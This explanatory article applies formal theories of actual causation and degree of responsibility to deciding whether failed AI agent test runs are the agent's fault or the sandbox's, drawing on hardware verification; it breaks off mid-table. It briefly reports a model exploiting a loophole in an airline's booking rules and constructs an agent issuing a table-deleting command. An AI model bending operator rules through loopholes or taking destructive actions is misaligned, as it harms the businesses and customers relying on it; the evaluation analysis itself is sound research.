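# Attributing agent failures to the agent or the simulator in sandbox evaluations

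## Background: causes, responsibility and the parts of an agent test

An AI agent is a program that works on a task over many steps, choosing each action based on what it has seen so far. Developers test agents in sandboxes, which are closed-off copies or imitations of the world where a mistaken payment costs nobody any money. When a run fails, the fault may lie with the agent or with the sandbox and the machinery around it, and somebody has to decide which. Computer scientists and philosophers have built formal tools for this kind of question, chiefly a definition of "actual cause" by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl and a measure called "degree of responsibility" by Hana Chockler and Halpern. They developed these tools using examples involving forest fires, elections and hardware designs, and most of the work is not about AI agents.

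*Demystifying evals for AI agents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a failed run that one could blame on either the agent or the test. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 model had to handle a flight booking under an airline's written rules. It solved the problem through a loophole in the rules, and the test recorded a failure. Anthropic considers this a creative solution that went beyond what a fixed test could handle, but an airline might not want a booking agent that looks for loopholes.

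If the evaluator blames the agent when the grading was too narrow, the score understates what the agent can do. If the agent bends rules it should keep and the evaluator blames the grading, the agent is deployed with a real defect that the evaluation didn't record. The effect of faulty tasks on scores can be sizeable. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re audited Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that agents carry out at a computer's command line, and found defects in 28 of its 89 tasks. After they repaired the tasks, scores rose by up to 12 percentage points across 19 agents, although the ranking of the agents hardly changed.

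### The parts of a test

The policy is the rule, program or model that the agent uses to choose its next action. For a language-model agent, the policy includes more than the model. Anthropic calls the software that feeds the model its inputs, carries out its tool calls and returns the results the "agent harness", and holds that a test of "an agent" tests the model and harness together. On this view, if the harness garbles a tool's reply, the fault belongs to the agent, even if the model worked correctly.

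The test environment is everything else that determines the run's result. A simulator imitates the world the agent acts in, such as a road or a database of flights. Tools are the functions the agent can call to look things up or change them. A simulated user, often a second language model with a script, plays the customer. Timers and resource limits end a run that takes too long or uses too much memory. The grader determines whether the run passed, preferably by checking the state of the simulated world, since an agent can report a booking that was never recorded in the database. Any of these parts can be defective, and a failure caused by such a defect is called an artifact.

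Resource limits can make it hard to tell whether the agent or the simulator caused a failure. ZenML, a software company that summarised Anthropic's study of these limits, explains that the system running a test can guarantee a container (the sealed-off space where the agent works) a set amount of memory and kill it if it exceeds a second amount. If the two amounts are equal, a momentary spike in memory use can end the run. The cause may be a wasteful command chosen by the agent or an unreasonable limit. *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals* reports a gap of 6 percentage points on Terminal-Bench 2.0 between the set-ups with the most and least resources.

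### One failure and a tendency to fail

"This model mishandles refunds" is a general claim, while "run 17 failed because the payment tool dropped a message" is about a particular event. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, separates type causality, which covers general statements such as that smoking causes lung cancer, from actual causality, which concerns particular events, such as one smoker's cancer last year. Hitchcock (2021) points out that people usually make claims of actual causation after the fact. Baier, Funke and colleagues (2021), in *From Verification to Causality-based Explications*, draw a similar line between looking backward from an effect that has already happened, which they connect with debugging, and looking forward to what events could bring about, which they connect with design.

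Benchmarks mostly measure tendencies. Because a language model's output varies from run to run, evaluators repeat each task and report a pass rate. They can't tell from a pass rate of 70 per cent why any of the failed runs failed. Repeating the task doesn't remove artifacts either. A grader that rejects a correct answer will reject it every time, so the pass rate will be stable but wrong. To find out whether the agent or the environment caused a given failure, evaluators need an account of actual causation.

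### A causal model of a small sandbox

A causal model consists of variables and equations that describe how some variables depend on others. Halpern calls a variable exogenous if factors outside the model determine its value, and endogenous if an equation in the model does. A context is one complete setting of the exogenous variables. The equations cannot be circular, so given a context, one can calculate the endogenous variables in order, and each has only one possible value.

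Take an invented sandbox, simpler than any real one. The agent has to write a file, a disk has to store it, and the grader passes the run if it finds the right file on the disk. Three endogenous variables describe a run:

- A = 1 if the agent writes the right file, and 0 if it writes a wrong one.
- D = 1 if the disk stores what the agent writes, and 0 if the disk is full.
- P = 1 if the task passes, and 0 if it fails.

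The equation P = A ∧ D makes P equal to 1 only when A and D are both 1. The context fixes the values of A and D. It includes whatever filled the disk and whatever led the agent to write what it wrote, including the random draws a language model uses to pick its words.

Suppose the agent writes the right file and the disk is full, so that A = 1, D = 0 and P = 0. An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value, overriding its equation, and recomputes the variables that depend on it. Here, setting D to 1 makes the task pass, which Halpern writes as [D ← 1](P = 1). The equations work in only one direction, so setting P to 1 by editing the score by hand changes neither the file nor the disk.

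The but-for test calls X a cause of Y if Y would not have happened without X. It is the ordinary test in law, and here it gives a clear answer. Without the full disk the run would have passed, so D = 0 is a cause of the failure. The agent's right file is not a cause, since a wrong one would have failed as well. The failure is an artifact. The four possible runs come out like this:

| Agent's file | Disk | Task | But-for cause of the failure |
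| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| right (A = 1) | stores it (D = 1) | passes | no failure |
| right (A = 1) | full (D = 0) | fails | the full disk |
| wrong (A = 0) | stores it (D = 1) | fails | the wrong file |
| wrong (A = 0) | full (D = 0) | fails | none |

The run with a wrong file and a full disk is a case of overdetermination. Either fault is enough to cause the failure, so the run would still fail if only one were removed. A tester who relied on the but-for test alone would therefore conclude that neither the agent nor the disk caused the failure.

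### The modified definition of actual cause

Halpern and Pearl published a definition meant to handle such cases in 2001 and revised it in 2005. Halpern's 2015 modification is simpler and stricter. In what follows, M is the model, u is the context, φ is the outcome to be explained, and (M, u) ⊨ φ means that φ holds in model M and context u. A candidate cause X = x, where X may be one variable or several, is an actual cause of φ if it meets three conditions.

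- **AC1.** (M, u) ⊨ X = x and (M, u) ⊨ φ. The candidate cause and the outcome both really happened.
- **AC2.** There are a set W of variables, whose actual values are w, and a different setting x′ of X, such that (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w]¬φ. If one changes X, while possibly freezing some other variables at the values they actually had, the outcome goes away.
- **AC3.** X is minimal: no smaller part of X meets AC1 and AC2.

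AC3 excludes unnecessary parts from a cause. In Halpern's example, without AC3, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, then dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also count as a cause. AC2, the main condition, is the but-for test when W is empty and X is a single variable, so every but-for cause is still a cause. AC2 also allows the variables in W to be held fixed at their actual values while X is changed. This matters most in preemption, where one event brings about the outcome before another event that would also have sufficed can do so.

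In the run with both faults, changing only A or only D leaves P at 0, no matter which other variables we freeze. Changing both gives P = 1. So the cause of the failure is the conjunction A = 0 ∧ D = 0, and the wrong file and the full disk are each "part of a cause". This can sound odd because people would ordinarily call each of them a cause. Halpern answers that what we call causes in everyday language often correspond to parts of causes in the definition.

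The combination of W, w and x′ that makes AC2 true is the witness. For the right file on a full disk, nothing is frozen and the witness is simply D = 1. For the run with both faults, it is A = 1 together with D = 1. A tester can treat a witness as a recipe for a replay, that is, for running the recorded episode again with something changed: alter these things, hold those fixed, and see whether the failure disappears. (Halpern doesn't discuss replays of agent runs, but an intervention on a sandbox amounts to one.)

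Halpern does not prove that his definition is the right one and doubts that anyone could argue this convincingly; the most one can show is that it is useful. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) gives the definition some support. It starts from the idea that a cause suffices for its effect, derives twelve definitions from that idea, and shows that one of them is equivalent to Halpern's. The British Society for the Philosophy of Science's review of Halpern's 2016 book *Actual Causality* warns that a formula that works well on mechanical examples can conflict with intuition in examples from law and everyday life.

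The agent in a sandbox acts on what it has observed, which complicates causal attribution. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022) applies the theory of actual causality to recorded trajectories of agents that each see only part of the situation. In one run, the Halpern–Pearl definition counts an agent's play at the second step as part of a cause. The agent held the cards 1, 2 and 3 at that step, but it holds 2, 3 and 4 in the witness, the counterfactual scenario used to establish the cause. The definition therefore tests the agent's choice against a hand it didn't have when it chose. Anyone who applies the definition to agents should check whether the witness also changes what the agent saw before it acted.

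### Degree of responsibility

Actual causation is all or nothing, which is often too coarse for a tester who wants to know what to repair. *Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) defines an event's degree of responsibility for an outcome as 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that event. An event that is not a cause has degree 0.

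Their example is an election with eleven voters. If Mr. B wins 6–5, any one of the six who voted for him could have reversed the result with no other change, so k = 0 and each of the six has degree 1. If he wins 11–0, one voter can reverse the result only after five others have switched and brought the count to 6–5, so k = 5 and each voter has degree 1/6. If he wins 1001–0, each voter has degree 1/501.

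Chockler and Halpern set out this formula for the original definition of 2001. The formula assumes that a cause is always a single event, as Aleksandrowicz, Chockler, Halpern and colleagues note in *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality* (2014). That assumption fails under the modified definition, where the causes in the 11–0 election are groups of six voters. *Causality, Responsibility and Blame in Team Plans* (Alechina, Halpern and Logan, 2017) gives an adapted version from Halpern's 2016 book. The degree is 1/k, where k is now the number of variables in the cause plus the number frozen in the witness, taking the smallest such total among the causes that include the event. In the 11–0 vote, a cause contains six voters and nothing is frozen, so k = 6 and each voter's degree is still 1/6. In the 6–5 vote, each majority voter is a cause alone, so k = 1 and the degree is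 still 1.

The two formulas agree on elections, but they can differ when the witness relies on holding variables at their old values. The original counts only the other variables that take a new value, while the adapted one also counts each variable held at its old value.

For the sandbox run with both faults, the adapted formula gives the wrong file and the full disk a degree of responsibility of 1/2 each. These degrees are not shares of the fault, because they don't have to add up to 1. In the 6–5 election, six people each have degree 1, for a total of 6. Similarly, the flight booking failed because the agent used a loophole and the grading didn't accept the result. The run would have passed if the agent had given the expected answer or if the grading had accepted the loophole, so each is a but-for cause with degree 1. Sometimes, then, the agent and the test are both fully responsible,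 and the formal definition gives no way to choose between them.

People who want to single out one side usually appeal to what is normal or permitted. Halpern's lecture slides, *Actual Causality*, give the example of a receptionist who runs out of pens after an administrative assistant and a professor each take one. Both acts are but-for causes, but most people name the professor as the cause because only the assistants had permission to take pens. Whether loophole-hunting or narrow grading departed from the norm depends on what the airline's rules were for. An evaluator has to settle that question before any calculation can favor one side.

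All of this assumes that the evaluator knows what happened. If the logs leave this uncertain, the evaluator can use Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame, which is the average degree of responsibility over the possible situations, weighted by their probabilities. They define it from the standpoint of the person who acted, while Alechina and colleagues define it from that of an outside observer, which fits an evaluator better. Suppose the evaluator is certain that the agent wrote a wrong file and thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the disk was full. The wrong file's degree of responsibility is 1 if the disk was fine and 1/2 if it was full, so its degree of blame is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 1/2 = 0.85. The full disk's degree of blame is 0.3 × 1/2 = 0.15.

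### Model checking

Engineers first put these definitions to practical use in model checking, a way of verifying hardware and software. The engineer describes a system as a graph of states and the steps between them, and writes a required behaviour in a formal language, for example that the system eventually grants every request. A program called a model checker then determines whether the system meets the requirement. If it doesn't, the checker produces a counterexample, which is a run that violates the requirement, such as one where a request is never granted. The checker's answer covers every run of the finite model, whereas a sandbox test samples only some of an agent's possible runs. But like the record of a failed agent run, a counterexample can be long and doesn't mark the step that went wrong. Baier and colleagues describe this as a gap between knowing that a system fails and understanding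 why. Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, describes how causal analysis helps to fill the gap, and notes that the verification work she surveys uses the Halpern–Pearl definition from before the 2015 change.

### The choice of variables

Suppose the evaluator adds one variable to the model of the run with a wrong file and a full disk. Let L = 1 if the disk loses a right file, so that L = A ∧ ¬D, and let the task pass if the agent writes the right file and the disk doesn't lose it, so that P = A ∧ ¬L. The new model gives the same result as the old one for every combination of file and disk. In this run L = 0, because there was no right file to lose. If we freeze L at 0 and set A to 1, the task passes, so the wrong file is a cause of the failure by itself. The full disk is no longer even part of a cause, since with a wrong file the run fails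 whether or not the disk is full. By the adapted formula, the agent's degree of responsibility is still 1/2 (one variable changed, one frozen), but the disk's has fallen from 1/2 to 0.

The opposite verdict is just as easy to get from the same run. If we replace L with a variable for "a working disk stores a wrong file" and rewrite the equation for P to match, the full disk becomes the only cause and the agent is no longer one.

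These models adapt one of Halpern's examples, in which lightning and a dropped match are each enough to burn down a forest. Halpern regards the verdict's dependence on the choice of variables as a feature, because adding a variable for how the fire started shows that the modeller cares how it started. That is reasonable if the modeller builds the model in good faith before seeing the verdict. But in a dispute between the team that built the agent and the team that built the sandbox, it gives whoever chooses the variables considerable influence over the verdict.

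Leaving variables out of a model also affects what can be blamed, because only endogenous variables can be causes. Anything an evaluator puts into the context cannot be blamed. Halpern's slides mention a traffic accident that an engineer blames on bad road design, a mechanic on bad brakes and a sociologist on the pub near the highway. Each answer is reasonable given what that person treats as fixed background. Alechina and colleagues explicitly left outside events out of their models of failed team plans because they wanted to divide responsibility among the agents only, though they note that adding such events would make the computation no harder. If an evaluator makes the same choice in the sandbox, the disk belongs to the context, and no failed run can be attributed to it.

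## Hardware verification: marking the cause of failure on a counterexample

The choice of variables is less open to dispute in hardware verification, because the counterexample and the specification supply them. A counterexample is in effect a table with a row for each signal in the circuit, a column for each state (roughly, each clock cycle) and a 0 or 1 in every cell. In *Explaining Counterexamples Using Causality* (2009), Beer, Ben-David and colleagues describe a way to find the cells that made the specification fail. IBM built the method into RuleBase PE, its formal verification platform, which marks those cells with red dots.

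The method is meant for a verification engineer, who checks a circuit that a logic designer has written and leaves repairs to the designer. She first wants to know when the specification failed and, if it combines several conditions, which of them failed. If the specification is "ERROR never occurs", she can scan one row for a 1. Other specifications are much harder to check by eye. In one of the paper's examples, a transaction begins when START comes on and ends when END comes on, and STATUS_VALID comes on some time later. No new transaction may begin until STATUS_VALID has arrived for the previous one and READY is on. To check this, the engineer would have to compare four rows over many cycles. One of the red dots marks START in state 9, where a new transaction begins too early. If START had been 0 there, the specification would not have failed on this trace.

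### Cells as variables

Beer and colleagues treat each cell, a pair of a state and a signal, as a variable in a causal model. An intervention flips the cell's value. The outcome to explain is the failure of the specification, which engineers write in linear temporal logic. This logic has operators for time. The formula G p requires p to hold in every state, F p requires it to hold now or later, and X p requires it to hold in the next state. The formula p U q requires q to hold at some point and p to hold in every state before that.

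A cell is critical if flipping it alone stops the failure, which is the but-for test. It is a cause if flipping some set of other cells makes it critical while the specification still fails. Take the formula G(a ∧ b ∧ c) and a trace on which all three signals are always off. Turning on a in the first state doesn't help, because b and c are still off. But if every other cell were on, that cell would be critical, so it is a cause, and so are b and c in the first state. This is overdetermination again, as with the wrong file and the full disk. Beer and colleagues use the Halpern–Pearl definition of 2001, which counts each of the three cells as a cause by itself.

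Flipping a cell sometimes leaves the result open. If p first fails in the third state, making p true there doesn't establish G p, since p could still fail later. Beer and colleagues count a change from "false" to "unknown" as enough to stop the failure.

The dots also explain only the first failure on a trace. Suppose every request must receive an acknowledgement in the next state, and the circuit ignores requests in both the third and fourth states. The dots mark the third state's request and the acknowledgement missing from the fourth state, but not the fourth state's request. In the team's experience, the first failure interests users most, and a small change to the algorithm would mark the others too.

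### The approximation on a short trace

Computing the exact set of causes is NP-complete, so the time needed can grow very quickly with the size of the problem, and an engineer who has just opened a trace doesn't want to wait. RuleBase therefore uses an approximation that starts from the whole formula and works down to single signals, following only the parts that are false:

- If a signal has the wrong value, it marks the cell.
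- If an "and" fails, it follows each part that fails. An "or" fails only when both parts do, so it follows both.
- If p U q fails, it follows q in the current state. If p also fails there, it follows p and stops. If p holds, it moves to the next state and repeats the step.

Beer and colleagues give an example where the algorithm goes slightly wrong. The formula is a U (b U c), and the trace has two relevant states: s0, where only a is on, and s1, where nothing is on. At s0, b U c fails because b and c are both off, so the algorithm marks both cells. Since a is on at s0, the algorithm moves to s1, where it marks a, b and c.

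| Cell | Marked | Exact cause | Effect of turning the signal on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| b in s0 | yes | no | none, whatever else one flips |
| c in s0 | yes | yes | satisfies the formula |
| a in s1 | yes | yes | leaves the result open |
| b in s1 | yes | yes | leaves the result open |
| c in s1 | yes | yes | satisfies the formula |

Turning on b in s0 could help only if b U c might still come true from s1 onward. But then the formula would not have failed, because a is on in s0 and b U c could still hold from s1. So b in s0 never changes the result. The algorithm marks it anyway because it checks only that each part of the formula it descends through is false, not whether changing that cell could change the result. The algorithm marks every real cause, and its only errors are occasional extra marks like this one.

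On three formulas that Beer and colleagues adapted from real specifications, the dots matched the exact causes. Chockler, one of the method's inventors, later wrote that the dots and the exact causes differ only on contrived examples. Most of the reported runs took less than two seconds, but the START specification took 70 seconds on a trace of 1,000 cycles. Beer and colleagues say, citing users' feedback, that the dots substantially shorten the time engineers need to understand a counterexample, but they give no timed comparison.

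### When single dots are not enough

A dot marks one cell, which can mislead when several cells matter only in combination. In the master's thesis *Revisiting Causality of Violations to LTL Formulae in Counterexamples*, Meng considers a controller that must acknowledge a request from either of two sources in the next state. Both sources send a request and no acknowledgement follows. Under the 2009 definition, each request is a cause, and so is the missing acknowledgement. But withdrawing one request would not have prevented the failure, because the other would still have gone unanswered.

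Meng therefore switches to Halpern's modified definition, under which the two requests together form one cause and the missing acknowledgement is another. The adapted formula for degree of responsibility gives each request a degree of 1/2 and the missing acknowledgement a degree of 1, a difference that is not visible when all three are marked with identical dots.

The modified definition is also simpler here. No equation links one cell to another, so an unflipped cell keeps its value and freezing it has no effect. The task is then to find the smallest sets of cells whose flipping makes the trace satisfy the formula. *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces* (2026) proves that such sets, as Meng and Alrajeh define them in later work, are the same as "contrastive explanations," which explain a classifier's decision by the smallest changes that would reverse it.

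Some failures are hard to describe as a set of cells. If p must eventually turn on but never does, the value of p in each state of the infinite run is a cause under the 2009 definition, so there are infinitely many causes. *Synthesis of Temporal Causality* (Finkbeiner, Frenkel and colleagues, 2024) computes causes that are themselves temporal properties, so a single pattern such as "p is always off" can replace the infinite list.

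### Why a specification passes

*What Causes a System to Satisfy a Specification?* (Chockler, Halpern and Kupferman, 2008) applied causality to successful checks before RuleBase's developers published their method for failed ones. A system can pass because it is correct or because the specification is too weak. Engineers measure coverage to find out which parts of the system matter to a pass. They flip a signal in one state and check the specification again. If the check now fails, the specification covers that state. Chockler and colleagues point out that this is the but-for test applied to success.

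Coverage can miss redundant causes. Suppose the specification is that every request eventually receives a grant, and the system's only path has one request followed by three grants. Removing any one grant leaves two others, so the specification still holds and covers none of the three. An engineer might wrongly conclude that the grants are irrelevant. If two are removed, whether the specification holds depends on the third. Each grant therefore becomes critical after two other changes, which gives it a degree of responsibility of 1/(1 + 2), or 1/3.

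How to read these numbers depends on what the engineer wants. Three grants for one request may mean that the specification should have required as many grants as requests, or that the circuit does unnecessary work. In a system that must survive faults, a degree of 1 is bad because one fault at that point breaks the specification. Chockler and colleagues suggest that a designer might require every degree to be at most 1/3, so that everything has at least two backups. An engineer who thinks only the first grant matters can add variables that record which grant came first, and the later grants are then no longer causes.

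A specification can also pass vacuously, meaning that part of it does not affect the result. For example, "every request eventually receives a grant" is true of a system that never sends a request. The standard check replaces part of the formula with "false" and tests whether the system still passes. If no request ever occurs, even "every request is followed by something impossible" passes, which exposes the problem. This too is a but-for test, and it can raise false alarms. If a specification requires p or q in every state and both are always true, the check reports each as irrelevant, though each would matter if the other were false.

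Chockler quotes an IBM team's report that about 20 per cent of specifications typically passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design. The team said these passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the environment (the model of the inputs the circuit receives). The figure comes from one company's experience in 2001 or earlier, so it is weak evidence of how often agent tests pass vacuously. The same kind of check is still in use. Certora's *Checking Specifications*, documentation for a tool that verifies smart contracts, describes adding an assertion that is always false to the end of each rule. If the rule still passes, no input reached the assertion. Certora cautions that this isn't a good measure of coverage.

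Agent tests can pass vacuously as well. Suppose a coding agent must never deploy software before the tests have passed, and it follows this rule in every run. If the sandbox's deployment tool was broken, the agent never had a chance to break the rule, and its perfect score is an artifact of the broken tool. An evaluator can check for this by counting the runs that contain a deployment. A count of zero is inconclusive, though, because an agent with a working tool would also make no deployments if it held back because the tests hadn't passed.

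### From marked events to the component at fault

The red-dot method needs only a trace and a formula. Beer and colleagues developed it for hardware and don't discuss AI agents, but they note that it works on simulation traces as well as counterexamples. An evaluator can therefore use it on a sandbox log if they can write the broken rule as a formula, which is easier for "no deployment before the tests pass" than for "be helpful to the customer". *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (2026) also treats the failing system, in this case software joined to physical equipment, as a black box. This helps when outsiders can't instrument a proprietary system.

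Suppose the coding agent deploys at step 3 of a run and the log shows no passing test result at steps 1, 2 or 3. The rule is (no deployment) U (tests passed). The method marks four cells, each a but-for cause: the deployment at step 3 and the missing result at each of the three steps. The evaluator now knows how the run broke the rule, but not whether the agent or the sandbox was at fault. The agent may never have run the tests, or it may have run them successfully and the sandbox may have lost the result. Sorting the signals by source doesn't help either, because the test result comes from the sandbox in both cases.

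The gap comes from the lack of equations between cells. When the evaluator flips the test result at step 1 to "passed", nothing else in the log changes, whereas a real agent that saw a pass at step 1 might have deployed at step 2. The altered log may even be one that the agent and the sandbox could never produce together. This doesn't matter to the verification engineer, who only wants to see how the formula failed before handing the trace to the designer, but an evaluator dividing a failure between agent and sandbox has to know what produced each value.

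In hardware, that information is in the design's code. *FVDebug*, by Bai, Bany Hamad and colleagues at NVIDIA, starts from the failed property and repeatedly queries a commercial model checker for the signal values that led to each value, going back 20 cycles by default. A language model, OpenAI's o3-mini from January 2025, then searches the resulting graph together with the code and the specification, and proposes causes. On 38 hardware failures, its best explanations scored 0.956 out of 1 for agreement with the known cause, as judged by a language model. The same model scored 0.783 when it received the trace, the code and the failed property directly, without the graph.

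Bai and colleagues also tried FVDebug on two failures from proprietary designs, each with more than 550,000 lines of code. The fault in both was in the testbench, the hardware counterpart of a test environment. In one, a testbench counter left out a path by which tokens entered the design. FVDebug identified the error in just over four minutes, and an expert agreed with the diagnosis.

In the other, a queue overflowed because the testbench put no limit on an input signal, so requests kept arriving after the queue was full. FVDebug called this a failure of "backpressure", the mechanism by which a full queue holds off new requests. That sounds like a fault in the design, but the expert called it a violation of the protocol for sending requests. The expert still rated the two diagnoses a strong match because both led to the same repair, a constraint on the testbench's input. If the protocol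 had required the queue to refuse requests when full, however, the same chain of events would have been the design's fault. An engineer who traces the overflow back to the input signal therefore still has to check the protocol to learn which side was responsible for preventing it.

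## A sandbox timeout that comes before the agent's error

The engineers who studied the overflowing queue knew the whole chain of events and only had to decide which side should have stopped it. Attribution is harder when both sides go wrong in the same run and one fault takes effect before the other can. This is called preemption, and the but-for test fails in such cases.

The following case is constructed. An agent has to correct one customer's address in a database, but it sends a command that would delete the whole customer table. The test allows an hour. A faulty timer ends the session after six minutes, just before the database runs the command. The run fails because the address is still wrong. Five variables describe it:

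- A = 1 if the agent sends the wrong command.
- T = 1 if the timer fires too early.
- K = 1 if the timer kills the session.
- W = 1 if the wrong command takes effect.
- F = 1 if the run fails.

The context fixes A and T, and the equations are K = T, W = A ∧ ¬K and F = K ∨ W. The equation for W includes ¬K because a killed session can't carry out a command. In this run A = 1 and T = 1, so K = 1, W = 0 and F = 1.

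### The timer as the cause

Under the but-for test, neither the timer nor the agent's command caused the failure. If the timer had worked, the command would have deleted the table and the run would have failed. The timer would still have killed the session if the agent had sent the right command.

The wrong command never took effect, so under the modified definition we can hold W at 0 while setting T to 0. Then K = 0 and the run doesn't fail, or in symbols [T ← 0, W ← 0](F = 0). So the early timer is a cause of the failure.

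The agent's wrong command, A, is neither a cause of the failure nor part of one. As long as K = 1, the run fails whatever the agent sends. Preventing the failure requires changing T or K, and each of those is a cause by itself, so the minimality condition AC3 excludes any larger set that also contains A.

Freezing W isolates the route by which the timer made the run fail. Halpern and Pass (2025), in *Causality Without Causal Models*, admit that the idea seems ad hoc at first and defend it with an example in which a person's gender affects a loan decision both through salary and through the lender's view of how reliable men and women are. To study the effect through salary alone, one holds the perceived reliability fixed and varies the rest.

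The timer's degree of responsibility is 1 by the original formula and 1/2 by the adapted one, which also counts the frozen W. The wrong command has degree 0 by both, so the adapted formula leaves half the responsibility unassigned.

### What a repaired test would show

If the evaluator repairs the timer and changes nothing else, W is no longer held at 0. The session continues, the command deletes the table and the run fails, so [T ← 0](F = 1) holds. The timer caused the original failure, but the agent would have failed without it. Identifying the cause of a failure therefore doesn't establish whether the agent would pass a repaired test.

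| Timer | Agent's command | Cause of the failure | Result with a working timer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| fires early | wrong | the timer | fails |
| fires early | right | the timer | passes |
| works | wrong | the wrong command | fails |
| works | right | no failure | passes |

Counting early timeouts as passes can inflate an agent's score. Suppose the timer fires early in 20 of 100 runs, and the agent sends a wrong command in 30 per cent of runs whether or not the timer fires. The recorded pass rate is 56 per cent. An evaluator who blames the timer for those 20 failures and counts them as passes reports 76 per cent. With a working timer, the agent would pass 70 per cent. Dropping the 20 runs also gives 70 per cent, but only because this timer fires at random. A timer that mostly cuts off long runs will tend to cut off those where the agent is struggling, so dropping them would overstate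 its pass rate.

The claim that the agent would have failed anyway also depends on the equation F = K ∨ W, under which the deletion guarantees failure. A real agent might have noticed the missing table and restored it from a backup. The log doesn't show whether this agent would have, because the timer ended the run before it could respond. To find out, the evaluator has to replay the run with a working timer, several times if the agent's choices are partly random.

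If the timer fires one step earlier, the log contains no wrong command. *Graded Causation and Defaults* (Halpern and Hitchcock, 2013) analyses a case with this structure. An assassin poisons a drink while a backup stands ready to poison it if the assassin doesn't. The backup never acts. If that inaction is held fixed, the death depends on the assassin, and the backup's readiness is not a cause. An agent that was about to delete the table when the timer fired is in the backup's position. Its readiness to err caused nothing in this run, but it is what a developer would most want to know about, and only a replay can reveal it.

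### The agent's error comes first

If the order is reversed, the command deletes the table at minute five and ends the test before the timer would have fired at minute six. The equations become W = A, K = T ∧ ¬W and F = K ∨ W. With A = 1 and T = 1, the command takes effect and the timer kills nothing, so W = 1 and K = 0. Holding K at 0 and setting A to 0 prevents the failure, so the cause is now the wrong command rather than the faulty timer.

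In both orders, F = 1 exactly when at least one of the two faults occurs. An evaluator who replays the run with each fault switched on or off will therefore get the same four results whichever fault came first. Those replays show what each repair would achieve, but the evaluator needs a record of which fault took effect to identify the cause.

If the log's timestamps are too coarse to show the order, the evaluator can treat it as unknown. Halpern and Pass do this in a similar case, where the context determines which of two events comes first or whether they coincide. On their account, an explanation has to work in every situation the evaluator considers possible. If the evaluator knows that both faults occurred but not in which order, the explanation is "the wrong command and the early timer", which they call trivial because the evaluator already knew it. Degree of blame is more informative.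 If the evaluator is 80 per cent sure that the timer came first, the adapted formula gives the timer a degree of blame of 0.8 × 1/2 = 0.4 and the command 0.2 × 1/2 = 0.1.

If the two faults take effect at the same instant, the outcome is overdetermined. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) gives the example of two simultaneous fatal shots. Under the modified definition, the two faults together form one cause. Karimian's *Causal, Strategic, and Combined Responsibility Anticipation and Attribution* (2025) treats simultaneous actions differently, allowing several separate sets of actions to each count as sufficient for the outcome. This approach may suit a sandbox where the agent and the environment both act at every step.

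### Dropping the intermediate variables

Many logs record only that the timer fired, that the agent sent a wrong command and that the run failed. A model built from such a log has no K or W, and its only equation is F = A ∨ T. The agent and the timer are interchangeable in this model, like the wrong file and the full disk, and each has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. These values are the same whichever event came first, so the model divides responsibility equally even in a run where only the timer had any effect.

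The finer model is better here, but adding variables doesn't always improve a model. As with the full disk, adding one variable to Halpern's forest fire example can make either the lightning or the match the only cause. For instance, a variable for "the match alone started the fire" makes the lightning the only cause, even though neither came before the other. That variable has the same structure as W, which is 1 when there is a wrong command and no timeout. Adding three variables, for lightning alone, the match alone and both together, makes the lightning and the match each a full cause.

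An evaluator therefore can't tell from the equations whether the timer really preempted the command or the modeller favoured one side. The evaluator has to check the equation for W against the sandbox by deliberately killing a session and seeing whether it still carries out a waiting command. If it does, the equation is wrong and the timer didn't preempt anything. No such test can justify singling out the lightning.

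### Three versions of the definition

The timer case is modeled on a standard example from philosophy. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it, and Billy's would have shattered it a moment later. The equations are the same if Suzy's throw replaces the timer and Billy's replaces the wrong command. K then stands for Suzy's rock hitting the bottle, and W for Billy's rock hitting it.

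All three versions of the Halpern–Pearl definition count Suzy's throw as a cause and not Billy's, but they reach this result differently. The modified version (2015) lets us hold other variables fixed only at their actual values. The original (2001) and updated (2005) versions also let us suppose that those variables had different values. In the timer case, we may then suppose that the agent sent the right command. The run would fail if the timer fired early and pass if it didn't, so these two versions count the timer as a cause.

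Without a limit on this freedom, we could also suppose that the timer worked and blame the command. The older versions therefore add a second condition. When the candidate cause has its actual value and the supposition holds, the outcome must still occur no matter which of the remaining variables we return to their actual values. The wrong command fails this condition because, if the timer works and W returns to 0, the run passes even though the agent sent the wrong command.

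The limit in the original version was too weak. In a counterexample by Mark Hopkins and Pearl, one man loads a second man's gun, the second man doesn't shoot, and a third man shoots a prisoner with his own gun. Under the original version, the loading is a cause of death because we may suppose that the second man shot and the third didn't. The updated version requires the death to occur even if we make only some of these suppositions. If we suppose only that the third man didn't shoot, the prisoner lives, so the loading is not a cause. The modified version gives the same result, since nothing we could freeze makes the death depend on the loading.

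In a sandbox version, suppose the agent writes a bad configuration file, no program loads it, and a timer kills the session. Under the original definition, the unused file is a cause of the failure. The failure would depend on the file only if a program loaded it and the timer did not kill the session. Because that takes two changes, Chockler and Halpern's formula gives the agent a degree of responsibility of 1/3. An evaluator who takes a responsibility score from older software should check which version of the definition the software uses.

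The versions also differ over shared limits. Halpern imagines two companies that dump 100 and 60 kilograms of pollutant into a river and kill the fish. A sandbox equivalent is a container where the agent's program uses 100 megabytes of memory, the sandbox's own logging program uses 60, and the system ends the run when the total reaches a limit:

- With a limit of 120, neither program reaches it alone, so each is a but-for cause.
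- With a limit of 50, either would reach it alone. The modified definition counts the two together as the cause, while the older versions count each as a cause.
- With a limit of 80, the agent's program would reach it alone and the logger would not. The modified definition names only the agent's program. The older versions also name the logger if the agent's program could have used, say, 50 megabytes, because the logger would then have made the difference.

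Halpern notes that the law would typically count the smaller polluter as a contributing cause in the last case, and he isn't sure what the right answer is. He proves that the modified version is the strictest, because anything that is part of a cause under it is a cause under both older versions.

| Event | Original (2001) | Updated (2005) | Modified (2015) |
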